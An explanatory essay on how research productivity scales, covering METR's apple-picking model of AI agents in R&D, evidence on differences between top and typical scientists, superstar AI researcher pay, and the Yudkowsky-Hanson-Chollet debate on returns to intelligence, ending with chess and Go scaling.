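Organizations have long passed problems upwards when workers can't solve them. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, models a firm in which ordinary workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and specialists handle the exceptions. This makes sense when it is hard to find out who knows the answer. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, extend the model to workers of differing skill, who decide how much to learn and whether to work alone or in an organization.

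Suppose each assistant meets eight problems a day, solves 90% of them, and passes the rest to an expert who needs an hour for each. The expert receives 0.8 questions a day per assistant, so an eight-hour day is enough for ten assistants. With an eleventh, more easy problems get solved, but the hard ones arrive faster than the expert can answer them. If the assistants could solve 99%, the same expert could support a hundred. The assistants save the expert time on easy problems, and save more as they get better, but the expert is still needed for the problems they can't solve.

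A firm like this gets new easy problems every day. In research, however, each discovery only needs to be made once, so weak researchers can run out of discoveries they are able to make.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, turn this into a model of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, the possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them, but agents can reach only those below a certain height. Agents cost less per apple than humans as long as low ones remain.

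Cunningham and Shetty write λ for the agents' reach, which has nothing to do with the parallel exponent, so the equation below uses h instead. If the apples are evenly spread and the whole tree has height 1, then:

apples remaining = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

- h is the share of apples that agents can reach.
- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent effort.
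- r_H and r_A are the rates at which a unit of that spending finds apples that nobody has picked yet.

The first term is the low apples, which both humans and agents pick. The second is the high apples, which only humans pick. The exponentials mean that each further unit of spending finds the same fraction of what is left within reach. (If the apples are unevenly spread, the share of apples below the agents' height takes the place of h.)

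Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as humans do, so h = 0.6, r_A = 5 and r_H = 1. Spending 0.36 on agents leaves half the apples on the tree. Doubling that spending leaves 42%, and no amount of spending on agents alone leaves less than 40%. Humans start more slowly but can get below 40%, and they catch up with the agents when spending reaches about 0.9.

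| Total spending | Apples left, agents alone | Apples left, humans alone | Apples left, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 0.72 | 42% | 49% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 41% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% | 10% |

To find the best mix, one compares what the next dollar would achieve in each use. At the start, a small amount spent on agents picks h · r_A = 3 apples per unit of spending, against 1 for humans, so the agents go first. Their return falls quickly as the low apples disappear. The two returns are equal once spending on agents reaches:

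(1/r_A) · ln( h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) r_H) )

With these numbers, that is 0.2 × ln 6, or about 0.36. All further money should go to humans. They pick high and low apples in the same proportion, so the balance between the two never again favours the agents.

The agents provide a head start of fixed size. Clearing half the tree takes 0.69 with humans alone and 0.36 with agents, a saving of 0.33 that never grows after that. Clearing 90% of the tree takes 1.97 instead of 2.30, which is 15% less, and clearing 99% takes 4.27 instead of 4.61, which is only 7% less. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with models in which better AI permanently speeds up research. In their model, each new generation of agents causes a jump, and then progress returns to the human pace until the next generation arrives. Progress may still look smooth if new generations come out often enough.

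Cunningham and Shetty connect the model to the law of motion by showing that if the level of technology, A, takes the form (ln(1/apples remaining))^(1/β), then human effort alone has the constant elasticity that Jones's model assumes. The elasticity of agent effort falls towards zero. In the example, unlimited spending on agents raises A only as far as spending 0.92 on humans would. Any fixed exchange rate for including agents in the research effort R would therefore be correct for only one amount of spending.

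This also affects how to read a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Cunningham and Shetty suggest rating an agent by the budget at which humans catch up with it. In the example that budget is 0.9, and doubling it to 1.8 leaves the agents at 40% but brings the humans down to 17%. So an agent that can do a week of human work can't do two weeks of it by running twice. On a loose reading of the evidence from early 2026, they put agents' contribution to well-studied problems at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. Either figure may be out of date by now, and the fourfold range shows how rough the calibration is.

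The rating also depends on the starting point. If humans have already picked half the apples, 30% of the original apples remain within the agents' reach and 20% above it. The agents can now pick at most half as many apples as from a full tree, yet they leave 20% on the tree instead of 40%. Agents therefore look most impressive on problems that other agents haven't worked on.

### What happens when the assumptions change

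The model's most consequential simplification is that search is independent, so humans keep looking over the whole tree, including the branches that agents have already stripped. Cunningham and Shetty say that people can in fact direct their attention, but that it isn't clear whether accounting for this would change the implications much.

Suppose that in the numerical example, humans ignore the low branches and put the same effort into the top 40% of the tree, so they find each apple there 2.5 times as fast. Clearing 90% of the tree then costs about 1.3 instead of 1.97, and clearing 99% costs 2.7 instead of 4.27. The saving now grows with the length of the project, because agents permanently take over picking the low apples. A third of all further spending goes to agents, and progress per dollar stays about two thirds higher indefinitely, which the original model rules out.

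Humans would have to know in advance which ideas are too hard for agents, and they often won't, so the truth is probably between the two versions. But the one-time jump depends on an assumption about how people search, as well as on some ideas being too hard for agents.

The model also uses a fixed supply of apples. In reality, a deep discovery often creates easy follow-up work, such as tuning the settings of a new training method. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this but leave it out. If each human discovery added new low apples, agents would always have something to do, but the pace would still depend on how fast humans made discoveries.

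Difficulty may not have a single scale. The model assumes that humans can reach everything an agent can, but Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air, higher than any human, but are bad at making partial progress for others to build on. If agents can reach some ideas that humans can't, the two groups complement each other more than the model implies. The model also defines a low apple as whatever an agent finds easy, so nobody can work out h for a new problem without letting agents try it.

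In a second version of the model, the tree is AI research itself, and agents grow taller as they harvest improvements. Each period is a generation of AI models, whose agents pick everything within reach. Above a minimum harvest, each additional unit of apples picked makes the next generation taller by b (Cunningham and Shetty write β, but it is not the difficulty exponent). If a generation is slightly taller, it picks f(h) more apples per unit of added height, where f(h) is the density of apples at that height. The next generation's gain in height is then b · f(h) times the last one's. Without further human help, the process sustains itself only if b · f(h) is greater than 1.

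If b = 1.5, an initial gain in height of 0.02 where the density is 1 leads to a gain of 0.03 in the next generation and 0.045 in the one after. Where the density is 0.5, the gains shrink from 0.02 to 0.015 to 0.011, and their total never exceeds 0.08. Rapid improvement can therefore stop at a sparse stretch of the tree until humans pick the higher apples that restart it. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and give no estimate of f(h) for real AI research.

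### Which parts of AI research fit which structure?

Fourie divides a research team's work into judgement and execution. The leader sets the direction and evaluates results, while the others run experiments, write code, collect data and develop proofs. AI takes over the parts of execution that people can write down as instructions, so a single researcher might eventually direct work that used to need a laboratory.

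At the benchmark values, Fourie's formula makes total output proportional to judgement^0.4 × execution^0.6. Doubling execution then raises output by 52%, and a laboratory whose leader has half as much judgement needs 59% more execution to produce the same output. Weaker minds can replace stronger ones more easily here than in the apple-picking model, because enough execution can make up for any shortage of judgement unless the leader has none. That seems plausible for moderate differences between leaders but much less so for extreme ones. Fourie finds no detectable effect of AI on research team size in the data through 2025, which may only mean that researchers had barely started using agents.

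Meyerson and colleagues are more optimistic about using many weaker models. They argue that splitting work into tiny, error-corrected steps could handle tasks on the scale of whole organizations without continual improvement of the underlying models. Their case is good when the work consists of executing tasks. Grading answers and running a standard set of tests on many models are nearly additive, and moving a large program to a new kind of chip is a chain of steps in which automatic tests catch many of the mistakes.

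Making many attempts and keeping the best one suits problems where a computer can score each attempt quickly, such as making a piece of code run faster. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at elicitation, which means getting better results from an existing model by changing its instructions or the software around it. Each attempt at elicitation takes few resources, so agents can improve the result in many small steps.

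They place pre-training at the other end. This is the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Testing a change at full scale takes a long time and a lot of computing, so picking the right change may require deep thought. A large training run also resembles Kremer's chain in some ways, since data, code and hardware all have to work together and a subtle mistake may show up only weeks later. In the public contest to train GPT-2 quickly, a training method from human research called Muon cut the time by 21%, while two changes by AI systems saved about 1% each.

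Cunningham and Shetty describe their sketches of these different trees as very heuristic, and nobody has measured h for any of them. But the difference between them could be large. If search rates are the same as before and humans can search the whole tree, agents with a reach of 0.9 would clear 87.5% of the possible improvements before it was worth bringing in a human. With a reach of 0.3 they would clear only 12.5%, and below 0.2 they would not be worth using at all, even though they find the apples within their reach five times as fast.

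## How much more do the best researchers achieve than typical ones?

Over a long career, a physicist at the 99th percentile receives about 7.5 times as many citations as the median physicist. That figure overstates the difference in ability, because luck, reputation and resources also affect citations. The difference that persists from paper to paper is closer to threefold, and even that may not come from ability alone. Still, it can be hard to make up for a threefold difference by adding more researchers when a researcher's best paper matters more than their total output.

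### Papers and citations

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers chemists and physicists had published. The number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later proposed that in a field of N authors, √N of them write half of all the papers. In a field of 10,000 authors, that would be 100 people.

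Lotka and Price described everyone who publishes, including students who write one paper and leave. People who stay in research differ much less in how many papers they write. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and at least once every five years. If Price's rule held for them, 54 of them would have written half the papers. The most prolific 10%, nearly 300 people, wrote only 24%, according to the paper's fitted curve.

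That last calculation comes from Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review that compares many occupations:

| Measure of output | 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Share of the total from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list (authors with at least six) | 26 | 46% |
| Citations to a physicist's whole career | 7.5 | 7.2% |
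| Papers by a physicist | 3.8 | 4.0% |
| Work done in jobs of medium complexity, such as cook | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| Work done in simpler jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.4 | 1.5% |

The last two shares are recalculated because the ones Daniel and Todd give, 3.7% and 3.0%, can't be right. For the top 1% of cooks to do 3.7% of the work, they would have to average 3.7 times the mean, but by the review's own figures even the best cook in ten thousand does only 2.2 times as much as the median. The correct shares are half as large. Daniel and Todd warn that they weren't "maximally diligent" about checking their spreadsheets.

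Achievement is therefore more unequal in research than in cooking, but far less unequal than in publishing novels or founding companies. Among companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the total value.

Most of these figures come from fitted curves, which are unreliable at the extremes. Several curves can fit most of the data equally well but give very different estimates of how much the best person in a million achieves. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) argue in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* that an earlier claim of a power law in job performance didn't follow from its evidence.

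### How much of the difference lasts?

Luck alone can produce enormous differences in outcomes, as it does among lottery players with identical chances. Sinatra and colleagues tried to find out how much luck contributes to differences between scientists. They measured each paper by its citations after ten years and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

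The simplest explanation would be that all scientists draw their papers from the same lottery and some buy more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues rejected this because scientists whose other papers are well cited also tend to write the biggest hits. Their own model gives each scientist i a personal factor:

citations = Qᵢ × p

Q stays the same throughout a scientist's career, while p is luck, drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of luck is 0.93 and the variance of Q is 0.21, so Q accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how well a single paper does. Over 28 papers, the median number for a career in the model, most of the luck averages out, and Q accounts for about 86% of the variation in how well scientists' papers do on average (again on a logarithmic scale).

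Q seems to be stable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of 823 careers, and in 95% of cases the two values differed by no more than chance would explain. A scientist at the 99th percentile of Q gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist, much less than the 7.5-fold difference in career citations, which also reflects how many papers people write and how lucky they are.

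A higher Q matters more for the best paper than for the total. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, compared with 250 for a scientist with a Q of 10. Writing twice as many papers would add about seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than fifty to the second's.

If we apply the best-of-many arithmetic from the previous section to these numbers, scientists with a median Q would need to write about 660 papers to have an even chance of matching the typical best paper of a scientist at the 99th percentile. That is nearly two dozen careers' worth. Matching that scientist's total citations would take only about three median careers. The 660-paper estimate depends on the fitted curve for luck being accurate far into its tail, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

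### What do early test scores predict?

Another way to separate ability from luck is to measure people's ability before they have done any research and then follow their careers. In the 1970s the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth identified 1,650 thirteen-year-olds in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later*, found that 4.1% of them had gained tenure at a major research university. The whole group had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents.

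That is an average of 4.6 articles each, but few participants published close to that number. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was one of the children in the study and wrote about the results in 2015, has published hundreds of papers. Most of the others must have published very little.

The study also followed a much more selective group, who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before they turned 13. Vanderbilt University (2014) reports that 44% of them had doctorates (including medical and law degrees) by age 38, compared with 2% of the general population, and 11.3% had tenure. In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel and colleagues (2016) followed 259 equally gifted children from a programme at Duke University. Of these, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% had tenure and 9% held patents by age 40. People with extraordinary early scores are therefore much more likely to have research careers, though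 most do something else.

Mathematics olympiad scores allow comparisons within this extreme group. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, teenagers selected by their countries attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations. The average score was 16 out of 42, so a perfect score would predict about twice the publications and three times the citations of an average contestant. Points on the hardest problems were the most predictive.

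The differences were larger for exceptional achievements. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as graduates of the top ten doctoral programmes. That ratio is based on very few people, since only about nine contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) makes the comparison across science more broadly. Only about 1,000 people a year win medals at the international science olympiads, but medallists win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes. Among gold medallists in mathematics, 3% win a major prize. A 2024 draft of the study put this figure at about 1.8% (one in 56), which gives some idea of how uncertain it is.

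These results make it hard to argue that the differences among top scientists are only luck, because the contestants were tested before their research careers began. But problem-solving skill at 17 already reflects years of training, and a medal can lead to opportunities at universities. Part of the effect also comes from who goes into mathematics at all, since only about 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in it.

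### Does science need its ordinary contributors?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through men who were "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). On this view, now called the Ortega hypothesis, great discoveries depend on a mass of modest, specialized results. The rival view is that a few people produce most of the important work and the rest contribute very little. It is named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

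In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, Jonathan and Stephen Cole (1972) used physicists' citations to test whether scientific progress depends on the work of many ordinary researchers. They found that even papers of minor significance relied disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. The Coles concluded that relatively few physicists produce the work on which later discoveries build, and argued that science would lose little if funders supported only excellent scientists.

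Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test with about 868,000 papers published in 2003 and nearly ten million references. The top 1% of papers cited other top papers more than less successful papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and smaller in the physical and social sciences. This counts against Ortega's view, which implies that highly cited and moderately cited papers should draw on moderately cited work to the same extent.

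Lazy authors who cite whatever is already famous could produce the same pattern. Bornmann and colleagues checked this by looking only at references to papers from 2002, which were too new to have become famous when they were cited, and the results barely changed.

References are still an imperfect record of influence. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced errors that had spread from one paper to the next in the literature on the Coles' study of citations. This is evidence that some authors cite works they haven't read. Reference lists also leave out most of what technicians and teachers contribute.

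A more serious problem is that we can't tell from citation counts what would have happened without the ordinary papers. Bornmann and colleagues concede that a notable share of the references in top papers are to work of medium impact, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it. A paper with few citations may still have been essential to the work that cites it.

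Funders would also have to know in advance whom to support. In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, it takes about 20 papers to estimate a scientist's Q to within 10%, and the median career has only 28. So a funder who wanted to support only the best scientists would first have to support many ordinary ones for a long time.

The economist Pierre Azoulay and co-authors used a more direct test in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), studying the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly. After the deaths, the collaborators published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. So the stars had made their collaborators more productive, though only modestly.

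*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al., 2019) examined research fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. The stars' collaborators published less in those fields, but people who had never worked with the stars published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive. A star's citations therefore overstate what the field would lose without that person, because other researchers would contribute more in the star's absence.

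### From output to ability

Sinatra and colleagues say that Q could depend on a scientist's education, institution or field as well as talent, and that the mathematics would be the same. The stability of Q shows only that something about the scientist or the scientist's position persists.

One possibility is that success brings more success. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. In 2018, Thijs Bol and co-authors measured a version of this effect in Dutch research funding. Early-career applicants who had just won a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who had just missed one, although reviewers had scored the two groups almost identically. Anyone comparing the groups after eight years would probably have thought the winners were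 better scientists.

Opportunity matters even among people with the same measured talent. In Agarwal and Gaule's data, contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with equal scores. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. Some may have preferred other careers, which would still affect their output but not their ability.

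Large differences in output can also come from small differences in ability that multiply. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) makes this point about intelligence, effort and social skills. In the physicist William Shockley's classic 1957 example, publishing a paper requires eight things, such as finding a good problem, recognizing a result and writing it up. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight will publish about 25 times as much, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

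This arithmetic also limits the gain from improving a single ability. If the colleague became 50% better at choosing problems and stayed the same at everything else, their output would rise by 50%.

Predictions of who will do well should give past records less than full weight. After their review, Daniel and Todd were slightly less confident that very large predictable differences in performance are common, though they still think such differences are widespread in complex work. They find the clearest evidence for them in science.

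### Why AI researchers' pay differs a hundredfold

Pay is another possible measure, and unlike citations it puts employers' own money at stake. It also varies more between researchers than citations do. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that AI postdocs earn around $50,000 a year and the most sought-after researchers at leading companies more than $30 million, a ratio of about 600. Even within those companies, the stars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. These figures are all rough, and those for the stars come from news reports.

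The comparison with postdocs partly reflects who is paying, because someone who moves from a university to an AI company can multiply their salary several times without becoming better at research. To explain the differences within companies, Epoch AI turns to the economist Sherwin Rosen, who argued in 1981 that small differences in talent can lead to huge differences in earnings under two conditions. One person's work must reach a very large market, and a larger amount of lesser work must be a poor substitute for better work, as with Kremer's chefs and quarterbacks.

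Suppose, for example, that an AI company has revenue of $30 billion a year and needs one person to choose its most important training experiments. A good researcher's choices would raise revenue by 1%, and a slightly better researcher's by 1.1%. The second person is only a tenth better but brings in an extra $30 million. If many good researchers are available at $1 million, rival companies could bid up the better one's pay to as much as $31 million.

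Both conditions matter. If the company earned only $30 million, the same edge would be worth $30,000. And if two good researchers could together raise revenue by 2%, the company would hire them for $2 million instead of the star.

Epoch AI argues that the second condition holds in AI because companies have only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments. Suppose a company can run ten at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher learns something from two. The difference is one of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. (AI Futures, a forecasting group, has its own estimate of how widely this skill varies.)

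The important assumption is that all the very good researchers learn from the same two experiments, so fifty of them get the company the same two insights as one would. Adding the star brings the total to three. If each insight is worth $10 million, a company that already has one very good researcher should be willing to pay up to $10 million for the star and nothing for a second very good researcher, even though the star is only 1.5 times as good.

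The result changes if the researchers think differently from one another. If each very good researcher learned from two of the ten experiments at random, two of them would together get 3.6 insights on average, more than the star's three. Real researchers are presumably somewhere in between, since they share textbooks and colleagues but don't all notice the same things. The star's advantage also depends on being rare, since a second star who learns from the same three experiments adds nothing either.

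Other things also raise pay. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize may pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning. They may also misjudge how much individual researchers matter.

Very high salaries are a problem for measuring research effort by spending, as Bloom and colleagues do. If highly educated workers earn $150,000, a single researcher paid $30 million would count as 200 people. If most of that salary is a superstar premium, measured effort would rise sharply even though companies had only started bidding against each other for the same researchers.

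The reason for gaps in pay also matters for simulated researchers. Epoch AI notes that if a hundredfold gap in pay came from a hundredfold gap in quality, an AI copy of a top researcher might speed up progress far more than a copy of an average one. If it came from superstar economics instead, the gap in quality could be much smaller. Epoch AI doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely much on this argument.

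But the salaries do provide some evidence about whether hiring more researchers can replace a star. A company that could get the same results from thirty researchers on $1 million each would have little reason to pay one person $30 million. Unless the company is paying mainly for trade secrets or is mistaken, it must believe that hiring more people won't give it what the star provides. In Epoch AI's example, that belief is correct even though the star is only 1.5 times as good, because everyone else has already learned what they can from the ten experiments.

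## Does greater intelligence keep paying off beyond the human level?

Chess and Go programs play far better than any human, so in those games greater ability brings better results well beyond the human level. Nobody has yet made a similar measurement for research as a whole. People who expect superhuman minds to achieve much more have mostly argued from human evolution, in which a few million years of changes to an ape's brain led to a species that can fly to the Moon. Their critics reply that the brain was only part of the cause, because flying to the Moon also required writing, schools and factories.

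### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to restate Good's intelligence explosion in terms economists could work with. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power or to improve its own algorithms, and either one lets it do more thinking. Yudkowsky calls the yield of this process the return on cognitive reinvestment and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to k further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, which was enough to double the neutron level every two minutes.

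If k is below 1, Yudkowsky calls the result an intelligence fizzle. Suppose work improves an AI only by the natural logarithm of the amount done. Then 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding those to the original 1,000 and trying again yields 6.915, almost no more than the first round. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, a view Yudkowsky attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. An explosion requires k to be well above 1 and each round to be short, which is possible if the AI can rewrite its software without waiting for new chip factories.

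Yudkowsky believes in the explosion, and the main reason is that human evolution doesn't look like a fizzle.

### What evolution suggests

Yudkowsky estimates that the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

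Over the course of human evolution, brains grew to four times the size of a chimpanzee's by Yudkowsky's figure (three times is the more usual estimate). The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, brains would tend to shrink and the energy would go to other organs. Because brains grew instead, Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring raised the marginal fitness return to brain size, meaning the number of extra descendants that came from a little more brain. Similarly, more efficient lamps can increase people's total spending on light.

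Population genetics also limits how small the gains can have been. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring has about a 6% chance of spreading through the species, and in a population of 100,000 it takes about 770 generations to spread. If brain improvements had become so hard to find that each gave only 0.03% more offspring, each would have had a 0.06% chance of spreading and would have needed about 77,000 generations, or nearly two million years, to do so. *Homo erectus* appeared roughly that long ago.

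Finally, Yudkowsky applies the curve to an AI that improves itself. Natural selection worked on brains from outside, and brain size rose in a roughly straight line or a bit faster. An AI would work on itself, so its efforts would become more effective as it improved. With that feedback, a straight line would become exponential growth, or faster growth still if the original curve were steeper. Yudkowsky also expects engineers to increase intelligence more easily than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead.

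This last step requires a unit of intelligence, which we don't have. We can measure skull volume from fossils, but if ability rises with the logarithm of brain volume, steady growth in volume means slowing gains in ability. Similarly, the same chip data can show research productivity rising or falling, depending on how productivity is measured.

The brain-size step is also weaker than it first appears, because it combines how much extra brain tissue improves cognition with how much better cognition improves fitness. If language made slightly cleverer people much better at winning allies and mates, bigger brains could have spread even while each extra gram added less to intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility and adds that selection on brains probably intensified over time, so the acceleration in brain size need not mean rising returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains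 than modern humans, which suggests that selection no longer strongly favored more volume by then.

Despite these caveats, the fact that evolution reached human intelligence without a hundredfold larger brain is good evidence that steady gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware.

There is also a selection effect, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the outcome. Yudkowsky answers with a model in which life must pass several very unlikely steps in a limited time. On the planets that succeed, these steps should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history, however unlikely each one was. The few million years between apes and humans, the period that matters most for this argument, are probably too short to include such a step, though one could have occurred much earlier, for instance in the origin of complex cells.

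### Culture and many small improvements

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008, and the debate was later collected as a book. Hanson doesn't think one large improvement separated humans from other apes. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain, without a clear difference in its architecture. He expects intelligence to progress as industry does, through many small improvements.

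Culture then produced much of the remaining growth in human abilities. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that the great leap in these abilities came long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and has sped up in recent centuries. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but nobody around them could teach it. On this view, the difference between stone tools and spacecraft is very little evidence of how much a better brain would add.

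*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes another objection, made by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. The rapid rise of humans may therefore show only that some easy gains remained. AI developers are already looking for gains in useful abilities, so fewer easy ones should remain. Christiano's argument makes a sudden jump less likely, but it doesn't establish where the gains run out.

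Yudkowsky replies that culture depends on individual ability. Chimpanzees with a perfect way of sharing knowledge would probably still never learn linear algebra. He also doubts that humans have used up the gains from sharing, since people have to rebuild each skill through years of study, while AIs could copy it. The printing press came long after speech and writing and still made a huge difference. But he also gives the counterargument that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may matter much more than going from a little to perfect accumulation.

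The evolutionary record can't settle this question, because we can't tell from it how much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from individual ability and how much from shared knowledge. Suppose humans achieve 10,000 times as much as chimpanzees. They could be 10 times as good at solving problems individually, with shared knowledge multiplying their results by 1,000, or 1,000 times as good, with shared knowledge multiplying their results by only 10. If a new mind exceeded us in individual ability by as much as we exceed chimpanzees, and had access to the same libraries, it would achieve 10 times as much as a human in the first case and 1,000 times as much in the second.

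### Do surroundings limit intelligence?

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more general objection in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence is always specialized for a body, an environment and a set of problems. A gifted child who grows up in the jungle doesn't become a scientist, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. In his view, people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do, and would also limit an AI with a superhuman brain.

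Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) objects that human brains are all nearly the same. Many colleagues thought John von Neumann the cleverest person they had ever met, but his brain wasn't a hundred times larger than theirs or ten thousand times faster. So we can learn almost nothing about minds outside the human range from the record of human geniuses, or from the roughly threefold differences between top and median physicists.

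MIRI also considers how AI progress would change if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast, rather than 1,000, because experiments would still take time. Only a very strong version of Chollet's claim, in which surroundings alone limit progress, would rule out any speedup.

Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI answers that most of those problems have no pattern, whereas the real world has many patterns. For example, one simple rule estimates a biased coin's chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and the rule works equally well for any other bias. General methods of learning therefore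 exist, and they differ in how general they are.

The same example shows where Chollet has a point. Once the rule has learned the coin's bias, it always guesses heads and is right 73% of the time. No superintelligence with the same information could do better. But if the flips repeat the sequence heads, tails, tails, someone who only counts frequencies will guess tails and be right two thirds of the time, while someone who notices the pattern will always be right.

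Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a later post in which Chollet says that intelligence has an "optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. That fairly describes the first coin, but whether it describes science depends on how many patterns humans have missed.

### Chess and Go

Games make it possible to measure ability well beyond the human range. In the Elo system, which chess federations use, the difference D between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's share of the points:

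expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess program that looks further ahead plays better, but the number of positions to examine grows exponentially with depth. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power therefore buys a linear increase in rating. Programmers have often measured gains of about 50 to 70 points per doubling, with smaller gains at the very top. Here is what a constant 60 points would mean for a program that plays against a copy with less computing power:

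| Doublings of computing power | Rating lead | Wins per loss (ignoring draws) | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 5 | 300 | 5.6 | 85% |
| 10 | 600 | 32 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Returns diminish steeply when measured in rating points, because each further point takes more computing than the last. But each doubling of computing multiplies the ratio of wins to losses by 1.41, however many doublings came before. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same shape as λ = 0.5 for researchers. The share of points won barely improves after ten doublings, because there is almost nothing left to win. Whether intelligence has logarithmic returns therefore depends on what is counted as a return.

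The exponent also varies between games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), the AI researcher Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. That is two wins per loss, so by this measure returns did not diminish. Jones notes that players would get the same result if each drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won, much like the contest for the best of many tries.

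Better software has had an even larger effect on chess than better hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and was rated around 2,700, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated 3,202 and used about a fifth of the computing power. At 60 points per doubling of hardware, a gain of 500 points would have required over 300 times as much computing power, so the better software was equivalent to about a 1,600-fold increase. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different pools of players. The figure for Deep Blue's computing power also seems to leave out its special chess chips, in which case the software gain was larger still.

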